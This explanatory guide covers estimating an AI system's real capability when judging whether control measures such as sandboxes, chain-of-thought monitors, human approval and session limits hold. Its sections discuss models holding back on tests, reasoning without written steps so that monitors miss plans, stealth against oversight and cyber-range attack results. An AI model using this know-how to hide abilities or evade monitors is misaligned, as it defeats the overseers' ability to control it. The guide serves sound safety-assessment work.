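# How to estimate a deployed AI system's actual capability when judging whether control measures hold

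## What is being estimated and why a control depends on it

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, capability estimation is the practice of judging what an AI system can do. Developers do it before they release a system, and outside testers and regulators do it to check the developers' work. Whether a safety measure counts as good enough often depends on this estimate. An organisation that lets an AI system work on its computers usually restricts the system, and many such restrictions hold only because the system lacks the skill to get round them. If someone has underestimated that skill, the restriction may be worthless, however carefully designed.

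### Models and systems

An AI *model* is a computer program, shaped by training on data, that turns an input into an output. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which read and write text in *tokens*, chunks roughly the length of a short word. Every token takes computing time, so limiting tokens limits how much work the model can put into a task. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model on extra data to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. With a scaffold, a model can work as an *agent*, carrying out a task of many steps, such as repairing a program or booking a trip, with little or no supervision. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

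A control has to hold against the system as deployed, meaning the model plus its scaffold, tools, computing budget and safeguards, in the form that users or staff actually reach. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper on the limits of AI testing, notes that an evaluator may draw the boundary round the bare model or round the whole deployed system. A new scaffold counts as a new input to the same model under the first boundary and as a change of system under the second. The second boundary is the useful one for judging a control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system tested under restricted access may pose different risks once someone connects it to stronger tools.

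### Capability, tendency and control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model can do badly under one set and well under another. Capability differs from tendency (also called *propensity*), which is what a system is inclined to do with its abilities. A model that could write a convincing fraudulent email but declines to has the capability without the tendency.

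*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a robber and a diamond to distinguish arguments for safety. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because the robber does not steal, or because the robber is in jail. The infant stands for a system too weak to do harm anywhere, and the robber who does not steal stands for a system with good tendencies. Jail stands for *control measures*, which are anything outside the model that is meant to prevent or catch harmful actions even if the model attempts them. Some robbers could escape a jail that holds others, so the argument from control still depends on what the system can do. The paper states the general claim as the AI systems being "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes given existing control measures".

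Four kinds of control measure are common in ordinary workplaces:

- A contained environment, or sandbox, cuts the system off from other machines and often from the internet.
- An automatic monitor, which may itself be an AI model, reads what the system does and blocks or reports anything suspicious.
- An access limit withholds files, passwords or spending authority that the job does not require.
- A human approval step holds an action back until a person has agreed to it.

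Some control measures depend on the capability estimate more than others. A machine with no network connection will contain a wide range of systems, while a reviewer who approves technical work is a safeguard only if the system cannot produce bad work that looks good to that reviewer. A record of good behaviour does not strengthen the case for relying on any of these measures. They exist in case the system's tendencies are worse than its owners hoped, and if a system has never tried to get past a barrier, its record is no evidence of whether it could.

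### The form of the claim

Most judgements that a control is good enough fit a single pattern: *control C is sufficient so long as the system cannot do X more often than rate r.*

Suppose that a firm gives an agent a server to look after. The server also holds an archive of payroll records, locked with a password that the agent does not have. C is the lock, and X is opening the archive without being given the password. The rate r takes more thought, because it depends on how many chances the system will get and how much risk the firm accepts. Clymer and colleagues attach the acceptable probability to a *deployment window*, the period that an approval covers, and they mention 0.1% as a possible threshold for a catastrophe. Say that the firm borrows this figure for its payroll. If the acceptable probability over the whole window is *p* and the system gets *n* opportunities, the chance of at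 least one failure is no more than *n* × *r*, so it is enough that

*r* ≤ *p* / *n*.

With 1,000 jobs in the window, each an opportunity, *r* is 0.001 / 1,000, or one in a million. That is far stricter than "it hardly ever works" suggests, and it gets stricter as the firm gives the agent more jobs.

The rate *r* assumes that the system tries every time, which is deliberately pessimistic. In Clymer and colleagues' account, control arguments likewise assume that some of the models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing harm. If a firm set *r* to how often its agent had gone after the archive in the past, it would be measuring the agent's tendency to try rather than its capability. If an approval leaves out the rate, "the system cannot do X" may mean only that nobody has seen it do X.

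### Three different quantities

People put at least three different figures into the claim as "what the system can do", often without saying which.

*Performance as shipped* is the system's score with its ordinary instructions, scaffold, budget and safeguards. *Performance after serious elicitation* is the best score testers can get. Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, through better instructions, better tools, more computing time and sometimes fine-tuning. *Performance reachable before the next test* is the score the system might reach before anyone tests it again, given updates and new techniques.

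A system's measured capability can be far below its actual capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo changed on a benchmark of computer security tasks. In the first published tests, the model exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. Other researchers then built a new scaffold for the same model, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had approved a control based on the 5% figure would have been wrong once that scaffold appeared, even though the model had not changed.

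The model is old now, but researchers still treat their best scores on it as provisional. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger token budgets in one simple scaffold. It presents the results as a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can achieve, since more elaborate strategies might raise the scores further.

A test score for the system as shipped is rarely the right figure for judging a control. In daily use, more people work with the system, for more hours and with more varied phrasings, than in any test, and some of them will get more out of it than the testers did. The score also mixes the model's tendency to refuse with its ability, because a model that refuses a task scores zero, just as a model that cannot do it would. Some testers therefore use "helpful-only" versions without the trained-in refusals, as *The 2026 Singapore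 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes.

How far elicitation should go depends on the threat. If the concern is human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers need to find only what a human user could draw out of the system. If the concern is a system acting on its own, that limit no longer applies, because the system might use abilities that no tester discovered. In both cases, the claim should use the elicited figure, with an allowance for whatever may change before the next test.

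### A capability evaluation in four steps

The researcher Joshua Clymer offers a working definition in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post on the blog of an AI safety research group. A capability evaluation, on this definition, produces a number that is an upper bound on the score particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Its purpose is to give a ceiling: the system will do no worse damage than this, here. Clymer describes four steps, which for the payroll archive would run like this:

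1. *Specify a risk metric.* The firm chooses the quantity it cares about, say the number of times per month that the agent gets into the payroll archive.
2. *Construct a proxy task.* A proxy task is a safe stand-in for the real action. Testers lock dummy archives in the same way as the real one, fill them with invented records and ask the agent to open them.
3. *Elicit capabilities.* The testers push the agent's performance on the dummy archives as high as they can.
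4. *Extrapolate.* They work from the dummy results to a bound on the real metric, allowing for how the real archive differs and how many chances the agent will have.

Each step can go wrong separately. The second and fourth depend on success at the proxy being necessary for success at the real task, a condition that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls proxy task validity. If an unlocked copy of the payroll records sits elsewhere on the server, an agent that fails on every dummy archive may still read everyone's salary. The test would then accurately measure the agent's ability to open locked archives, but not its ability to read the payroll records.

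Clymer's definition also ties the bound to one deployment. If the model, the scaffold or the surroundings change, the bound no longer applies as it stands. Clymer proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as conditions change.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

The definition calls for an upper bound on the system's capability, but a test directly provides only a lower bound. Suppose that testers prepare twenty dummy archives and the agent opens one. If it did the task honestly and did not exploit a flaw in the test, then the system can open archives of this kind. The firm's claim also fails, because a system whose true success rate was one in a million would open one of twenty archives in only about one such test in 50,000.

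Now suppose that the agent fails all twenty attempts. This establishes nothing new about its ability, for two reasons. First, the agent may have been unlucky, since a system that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all twenty attempts about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). More attempts would reduce this problem. Second, all twenty attempts may have failed for the same removable reason, such as a missing tool or a token budget that ran out halfway. In that case, a thousand attempts in the same set-up would fail too, even though the agent might succeed in a better one.

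Barnett and Thiergart argue that a completed task "conclusively establishes" a capability. They also argue that evaluations cannot set any upper bound on capability under present methods, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of a system. Casper and colleagues likewise judge that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

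Mahran gives a formal version of this argument, which concerns *discrimination*, the ability to tell two inputs apart. A system needs this ability for any task that depends on the difference. A system that can tell two inputs apart can always answer as though it could not, but one that cannot must give both the same answer, and a tester who tries both will notice. Tests of behaviour can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they cannot show that it fails to draw one unless the model cooperates. This result concerns what is possible in principle and leaves open whether a particular model could work out which answers would hide its ability. Still, any claim that a system cannot do something, if based on testing alone, assumes that the model was not holding back.

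Barnett and Thiergart's objection conflicts less with Clymer's upper bound than it seems to, because they object to inferring such a bound from a failed test alone. Clymer and colleagues agree that showing an ability is easier than showing its absence, but they hold that some failures are informative. If testers fine-tune a model on human demonstrations of a task and it still cannot do the task, that is strong evidence of inability, at least for the methods the demonstrations covered. Clymer and colleagues also want developers to show a *safety margin*, a gap between what the system can do and the level at which it would be dangerous. For example, an agent's failure to open an archive with a three-letter password is more reassuring than a narrow failure to get past the real safeguard.

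So a ceiling on capability always depends on an argument. The tests find a floor, and the testers must then argue that they looked for the right abilities, used a valid proxy and came close to the system's best performance. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend those assumptions. It seems right to ask the same of a private firm's estimate, since a low score alone doesn't show whether the system is weak or the test was inadequate.

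Successes on a test also give only limited evidence of a system's capability. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a system that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. The system may perform considerably better on real tasks, because real settings allow approaches that the testers never tried.

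### What each error costs

Underestimating a system's capability leaves in place a control that does not hold. Worse, there is no warning, because the payroll archive looks just as secure after the agent becomes able to open it as it did before. The firm may keep adding jobs, and therefore opportunities, based on the old estimate.

Overestimating an agent's capability wastes money and useful work, and the expense is visible from the start. If the firm decides that its agent is too capable to act alone and has a person approve each of its 200 daily actions, at five minutes each, the reviews take nearly seventeen hours of staff time a day. If the agent is in fact harmless, that time is wasted, and the firm may well also give up on jobs that the agent could have done safely. Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma": acting too early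 can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

Testers are also more likely to underestimate a system's capability than to overestimate it. The worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, and Casper and colleagues conclude that most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case. An estimator who reports the test results without adjustment will therefore tend to underestimate capability, and nobody will notice the error until the control fails.

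## Working out which abilities would defeat the control

"The agent cannot open the payroll archive" is a claim about an outcome that the agent could reach in several ways, so no single test covers it. The agent might break the lock, come across the password in an old file, or talk an employee into sharing it. These take different skills, and an agent could be bad at one and good at another. Before testing anything, the estimator has to list the abilities that could make the claim false.

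### From the control to a list of abilities

The work takes five steps:

1. *State what the control assumes.* Write one sentence for each control, such as "The lock protects the archive so long as the agent cannot get in without being given the password."
2. *List the routes.* A route is any way in which that sentence could turn out false. The payroll archive has at least the three just mentioned.
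3. *Break each route into abilities.* If a monitor watches the server, breaking the lock takes security skill and also the ability to work without setting off the monitor.
4. *Decide how the abilities combine.* Some routes need every ability on the list. For others, any one of several will do.
5. *Choose a proxy task and a threshold for each ability.* The threshold is the score at which the firm would stop relying on the control. The firm should fix it before seeing any results.

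Step 4 is easy to skip, but it determines how much testing the firm has to do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Testers must therefore rule out both abilities to place a model below that level. Less testing is needed when a route requires several abilities together, because testers can rule out the route by showing convincingly that the system lacks one of them.

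### How the numbers combine

Suppose that the agent opens 20% of the dummy archives and gets past the monitor in 10% of attempts, and that the route needs both. If the two kinds of success are unrelated, they coincide in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attempts. But perhaps the agent gets past the monitor only on its best attempts, which are also the ones in which it opens the archive. Then the figure is 10%. For two abilities with success rates *a* and *b*, the rate of joint success can lie anywhere in the range

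max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

Unless testers have run the route from end to end, the safe estimate of how often it succeeds is the upper limit, which is the success rate of the weaker ability.

Now suppose that either ability would be enough by itself. If they are unrelated, at least one succeeds in 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28% of attempts. If they are related, the figure could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. Adding the rates gives 30%, so it is safe here and loses little accuracy. But the risk can grow with the number of alternatives. Ten routes that each succeed 1% of the time could together succeed 10% of the time, so the firm has to divide the failure rate it can accept among all of them.

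Multiplying does the most damage when testers are unsure how strong the system is. Say that a route needs three abilities. The testers think it 90% likely that they have seen the agent near its best, in which case it manages each ability 2% of the time. They allow a 10% chance that a better scaffold would lift all three to 90%. The average for each ability is then 10.8%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 0.13%. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

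0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3%.

That is nearly sixty times as high, because the same improvement raises all three abilities at once.

How closely real abilities improve together is an empirical question. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous ability and the simpler one expected to precede it may appear at the same time if some "third factor" underlies both. Abilities may also improve at different rates. If an agent got better at breaking locks but no better at avoiding the monitor, the firm could give that weakness some weight in judging whether the control holds, but only as long as fresh tests confirmed the gap.

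### Tests for four common controls

The table gives a starting point for the controls that most workplaces use.

| Control measure | What the system must be unable to do | Ability to test | Typical proxy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Get out of the environment or into protected machines | Security skill | Reach a set goal on a simulated network |
| Monitor that reads written reasoning | Work out a harmful plan without writing it down | Problem-solving without written steps | Answer hard questions with no written working |
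| Human approval | Get a harmful action past the reviewer | Persuasion, and making flawed work look sound | Submit a mix of sound and flawed work to real reviewers |
| Limit on session length | Finish the harmful task before the session ends | Long-task ability | Complete tasks of graded length, timed on human experts |

Human approval is the hardest of these to test, since the test needs people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. It recommends measuring people alone, the model alone, and the two together, and warns that fixed question sets miss what happens over a long exchange between a person and a model. A firm testing its reviewers can also use a human baseline. If reviewers miss 15% of the flaws that a colleague plants and 40% of those that the agent plants, the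 gap shows how much the agent's skill contributes. Whether the control holds depends on the 40% miss rate, though, and the test should use the reviewers who will do the job, with their usual workload.

A standard measure of long-task ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a system is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Session limits are set in machine hours or tokens, so the estimator also needs to know how many of these the system uses to do an hour of expert work.

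### Measuring reasoning without written steps

Language models often work through a problem in text, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes it as typical for one AI agent to review another's actions and chain of thought. The chain of thought helps only if the model needs to write its plans down.

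Testers can measure how much a model can do without written reasoning by forbidding it and seeing how hard the questions can get before the model fails. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies this method to 43 benchmarks and converts the results into time horizons. The horizon without written reasoning doubled about once a year, with doubling times ranging from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. Kwa and colleagues had earlier estimated a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks in which models could reason in writing. Redwood attributes the difference to written reasoning, which it says produced most of the gains since GPT-4. Some of its benchmark questions test factual recall, so the horizons partly reflect memory.

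More recent figures suggest that a firm should not plan around that slower trend. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before had managed problems longer than about 6 minutes. Going from 6 to 40 minutes takes 2.7 doublings, which would need nearly two years even at the fastest rate in Redwood's data. The comparison is rough, because the questions and the human baselines differ.

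A firm can use these minutes to set a threshold. If a competent person would need half an hour's thought to plan the action the monitor is meant to catch, a 6-minute model would probably have to write some of the plan down, and a 40-minute model might not. The firm would want the planning time to be well above the model's figure, because skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to planning, and a figure based on a 50% success rate greatly overstates how safe the control is.

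OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect further rises in models' ability to reason without writing. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at this, and some architecture changes improved it too. The study also measures how far a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can follow a model. Either ability could defeat a monitor that reads only reasoning text, so a low score on one of them is not enough to show that the control holds.

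*Opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of computation a model can carry out before its work has to pass through something a person can read. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to calculate it from a model's architecture. Because the calculation uses no test questions, the result can't be lowered by a model holding back or by careless testing. However, it measures how much hidden reasoning the architecture allows, and a model may not use that capacity well.

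Google DeepMind ran a broader set of tests in 2025, covering two abilities that a system would need to work against its overseers unnoticed. Five tests dealt with stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get round it, and eleven dealt with situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running. None of the leading models of the time showed a worrying level of either. That finding is too old to support any current approval. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

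### From the proxy to the real task

Several assumptions must be true for a low score on a proxy task to count as evidence that a control holds. Barnett and Thiergart name most of the assumptions below and judge how far anyone can justify them. A firm could carry out the checks.

- **The list of routes is complete.** Barnett and Thiergart think that testers might justify this where the threat is human misuse, if they know the field as well as the attackers do. They are much more doubtful about systems acting on their own, which may notice routes that people do not. A firm can ask people who did not design the control to draw up their own list. It can also give the system a goal with no suggested method and see whether it takes a route that nobody had written down.
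- **Success at the real task requires success at the proxy.** One counterexample refutes this, so testers should look for a system that fails the proxy and still manages something close to the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical check. Testers place tasks on a common scale of similarity and find out whether scores on the proxy predict scores on similar tasks. Their example of a passing mark is an *R*² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That is a low bar for a security decision, since up to three quarters may remain unexplained.
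- **The test was large enough for a failure to mean something.** Vaccaro and colleagues want studies with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because a missed danger costs more than a false alarm. For an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts, a 95% chance of seeing even one success takes 59 attempts.
- **The testers got close to the system's best performance.** Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify this for a system acting on its own.
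- **An early-warning task gives early warning.** Some proxies stand for a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the simpler ability really is a prerequisite and if the gap between the two is long enough for someone to act. Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody can yet establish either point rigorously. Testers can at least run older models through both tasks and see in what order, and how many releases apart, they passed.

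### Thresholds and the Zero Energy result

Somebody still has to decide what score is too high, usually by asking experts how difficult the real barrier is. A recent AISI test shows that such judgements can become badly outdated.

AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which it tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A specialist security firm helped build it, and the UK's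 National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median computing cost of $168. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

Some of the test's limits may have made the models look more capable, and others less. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that no security team, human or AI, was there to respond, that the goal was narrow, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. The set-up mistake matters most for judging the experts' forecast, because the models did not face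 quite the network the experts had in mind. It does not fully explain the forecast's error, since the older model failed on the range every time.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, also reports a sharp rise in skill from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software and mobile systems.

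One weakness of thresholds defined in words is that they leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's definition includes the term "hardened" targets, and whoever builds the test must decide much of what that means. When OpenAI first assessed GPT-6 Astra against its Critical level, it concluded only that it could not rule the level out. That uncertainty is already a reason to stop relying on a control that depends on the model being incapable at that level.

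An expert's opinion that a barrier will hold reflects the methods the expert knows and how long people would need to get past it. A firm can use that opinion as a first guess, then test the strongest available system against a copy of the control. To leave a safety margin, the firm should also set the threshold on something easier than the real barrier, so that the system reaches the threshold while the real barrier still holds. A threshold of 50% success on Zero Energy itself would have given no warning, because one tested model failed every attempt and the next succeeded every time.

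The run times give similar reason for caution about limits on session length. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If a firm had capped sessions at 24 hours based on the first figure, it would have lost most of that protection with the next version of the model.

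## Recording what is actually running

A system can change while its name stays the same, and a firm then has no new version number to show that its old figures may no longer apply. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model went offline internationally three days later under US export controls and returned on 1 July, according to *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). Anthropic replaced one safeguard within days of the launch, added another for the return, and later changed the model that takes over when a safeguard blocks a request. "Tested on Claude Fable 5" could therefore refer to at least four different systems.

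### The configuration record

An assessor needs a written record of everything that could change what the system can do. It helps to make one record for the system as tested and another for the system as deployed, because any difference between them is a reason to doubt that the test result applies to the deployed system.

| Item | What to write down | Example for the payroll firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
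| Model snapshot and date | Exact model identifier and the dates of the test | Identifier copied from the logs; 1–3 December |
| Reasoning setting | How much the model may think before it answers | High, set explicitly |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | Version 14, saved with the results |
| Scaffold | Name and version | In-house, version 3.2 |
| Tools and internet | Everything the agent can call or reach | Command line and file search; no internet |
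| Limits | Tokens and time per job | 2 million tokens or 4 hours |
| Parallel agents | How many work together | Up to 3 |
| Memory | What carries over between turns and jobs | A notes file |
| Safeguards | Filters that can block or alter a request | The vendor's public set |
| Fallback routing | Which model answers a blocked request | None; the job stops with an error |
| Hosting provider | Whose machines run the model | The vendor's own |

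Several of these items measurably change the scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and performance document for Fable 5 and its sibling, Mythos 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, a single agent scored 88.0% and a team of agents scored 93.3%. The scaffold also affects scores, at least because some scaffolds time out more often than others.

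The record should give each setting's actual value, because a vendor can change a default. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium. Most users stayed on the new default, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from the testing firm Vals AI, lists the provider, the effort setting and an output limit of 128,000 tokens, but gives three other settings only as "Default".

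The number of runs also belongs in the record. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research nonprofit METR describes choosing a scaffold on a small development set, running each task in a larger set six times, and checking afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Scores will differ a little even when the records match. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, the benchmark's maintainer measured 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic measured 83% with the same scaffold and reasoning setting on its own machines.

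### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra *classifiers*, programs that sort requests into allowed and blocked. These classifiers detect requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, or work on building frontier AI.

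After a block, the response a user gets depends on how the request was sent. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model, which at launch was the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user (Anthropic, 2026). Through the API, which other programs use to send requests to a model, the user gets a refusal with a reason unless the developer has switched on a fallback. Some other interfaces always fall back and record the switch as an event in the session. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers using Claude Code had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

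The table gives Anthropic's own results for the three models.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ExploitBench (average stages reached, out of 16) | 10.75 | Not scored | 5.56 |

On software repair tasks, testing Fable 5 measures the underlying model almost exactly. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of the Fable 5 trials, so the score reflects a mix of models. That score is closer to Opus's than to Mythos's, even though Opus took over in only about a fifth of the trials. Unless this is due to chance, either the blocked tasks were harder than average or switching models partway through lowered the score.

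ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave no score for Fable 5 because the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. An assessor who tested security skill through the public product with fallback on would mostly have measured Opus 4.8 and recorded about half the true figure.

Scoring refusals as failures can distort a result even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but 55.56% when every refusal counted as wrong, which dropped the model from second place to 94th. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same benchmark, so the missing answers are not evidence that the model lacks scientific knowledge.

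A vendor's average fallback rate is a poor predictor of the rate in a given test. At launch, Anthropic put the rate at under 5% of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8% of its tasks, and Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported about 35%. An assessor should therefore count three outcomes separately: tasks the main model finished alone, tasks a fallback model helped with, and tasks that ended in a refusal. Vals AI did something close to this for Fable 5.1. Fallback models had helped with 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench tasks, and counting those 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. That is a drop of 16 tasks, so 16 of the 23 had been successes.

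### Which version to test

The right version depends on what the control is supposed to stop.

If the control has to hold against the agent itself, as the lock on the payroll archive does, the relevant capability is what the model can do without its classifiers. A classifier is another control, which may miss a request and which the vendor can retune at any time. A firm can count the classifier as protection only with separate evidence of how often it misses requests. Multiplying that rate by the model's success rate is safe only if the classifier's misses and the model's successes are unrelated.

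If the concern is outsiders misusing the public product, testers need to test that product through each interface outsiders can reach. They also need an estimate of how often someone defeats the safeguards, since that person would have the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's testing suggests that defeating them is extremely difficult but not impossible.

A firm can test either version on work that does not trigger the classifiers. For example, if it wants to know whether its agent can get flawed code past a reviewer, it can test Fable 5, as long as the logs contain no fallbacks.

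Most firms cannot test the version without classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two products still share one underlying model and that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. A firm without access can treat the published Mythos results as a lower bound on the model's capability and record the result of every blocked task in its own tests as unknown.

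When judging a control, the version of the system without classifiers is the one to worry about, because a classifier is all that separates it from the public version. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that the public cannot reach the version without classifiers, and that a score with classifiers describes a product that keeps changing. That is a fair complaint from someone choosing a tool.

### Changes without notice

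Vendors also change systems by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced weeks of complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Users who reached a wrong server also tended to stay on it. Two careful testers could therefore have measured Sonnet 4 on the same afternoon and got different results.

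The other two faults corrupted the choice of the next token, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Claude Code had a similar episode in spring 2026. Besides the lower effort setting, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt also told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's tests before release showed no harm from that line, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so a firm that ran its agent in Claude Code but tested through the API would have missed these problems. Testing in Claude Code that April might have led the firm to underestimate what the same model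 could do.

One change that June was deliberate. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model at first gave weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI development before then may have measured the weakened answers rather than the model's full capability, and could not have told this from the logs.

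The July relaunch of Claude Fable 5 shows how an announced change can look like a loss of ability. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a June score of 65.5% (±6.2 points) on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. After the relaunch, the score was 54.8%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes nearly all of the drop to debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores on tasks about building and connecting systems fell by two points. The new cybersecurity classifier is a more likely cause than the weakness in diagnosis that Mercor suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the classifier blocks harmless debugging requests more often, and Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests.

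The fallback model also changed. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, blocked requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability than Fable 5. But Opus 5 outperformed Fable 5 on eight of the thirteen benchmarks Buntz compared, so an assessor can no longer assume a fallback answer is weaker than one from Fable 5.

### Hosts and substituted models

Anyone can download and run a model with *open weights*, so many companies may offer the same model under the same name, and some may not actually run it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model, for instance by using it for only some requests, or by recognising benchmark questions and using the advertised model only for those. A test on such a service could underestimate the advertised model's capability.

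Honest hosts also run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It sets aside ten services as special cases because they stored the weights at very low numerical precision, added their own system prompt, or ignored the user's *temperature*, the setting for how random the model's word choices are. The other 26 also made undocumented choices about how the model picks words. Any method for detecting substitution has to allow for these differences.

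API-TAIL does so by running the claimed model locally and checking how surprising each returned answer is to it. For an answer of *L* tokens, the score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), summed over *t* = 1 to *L*,

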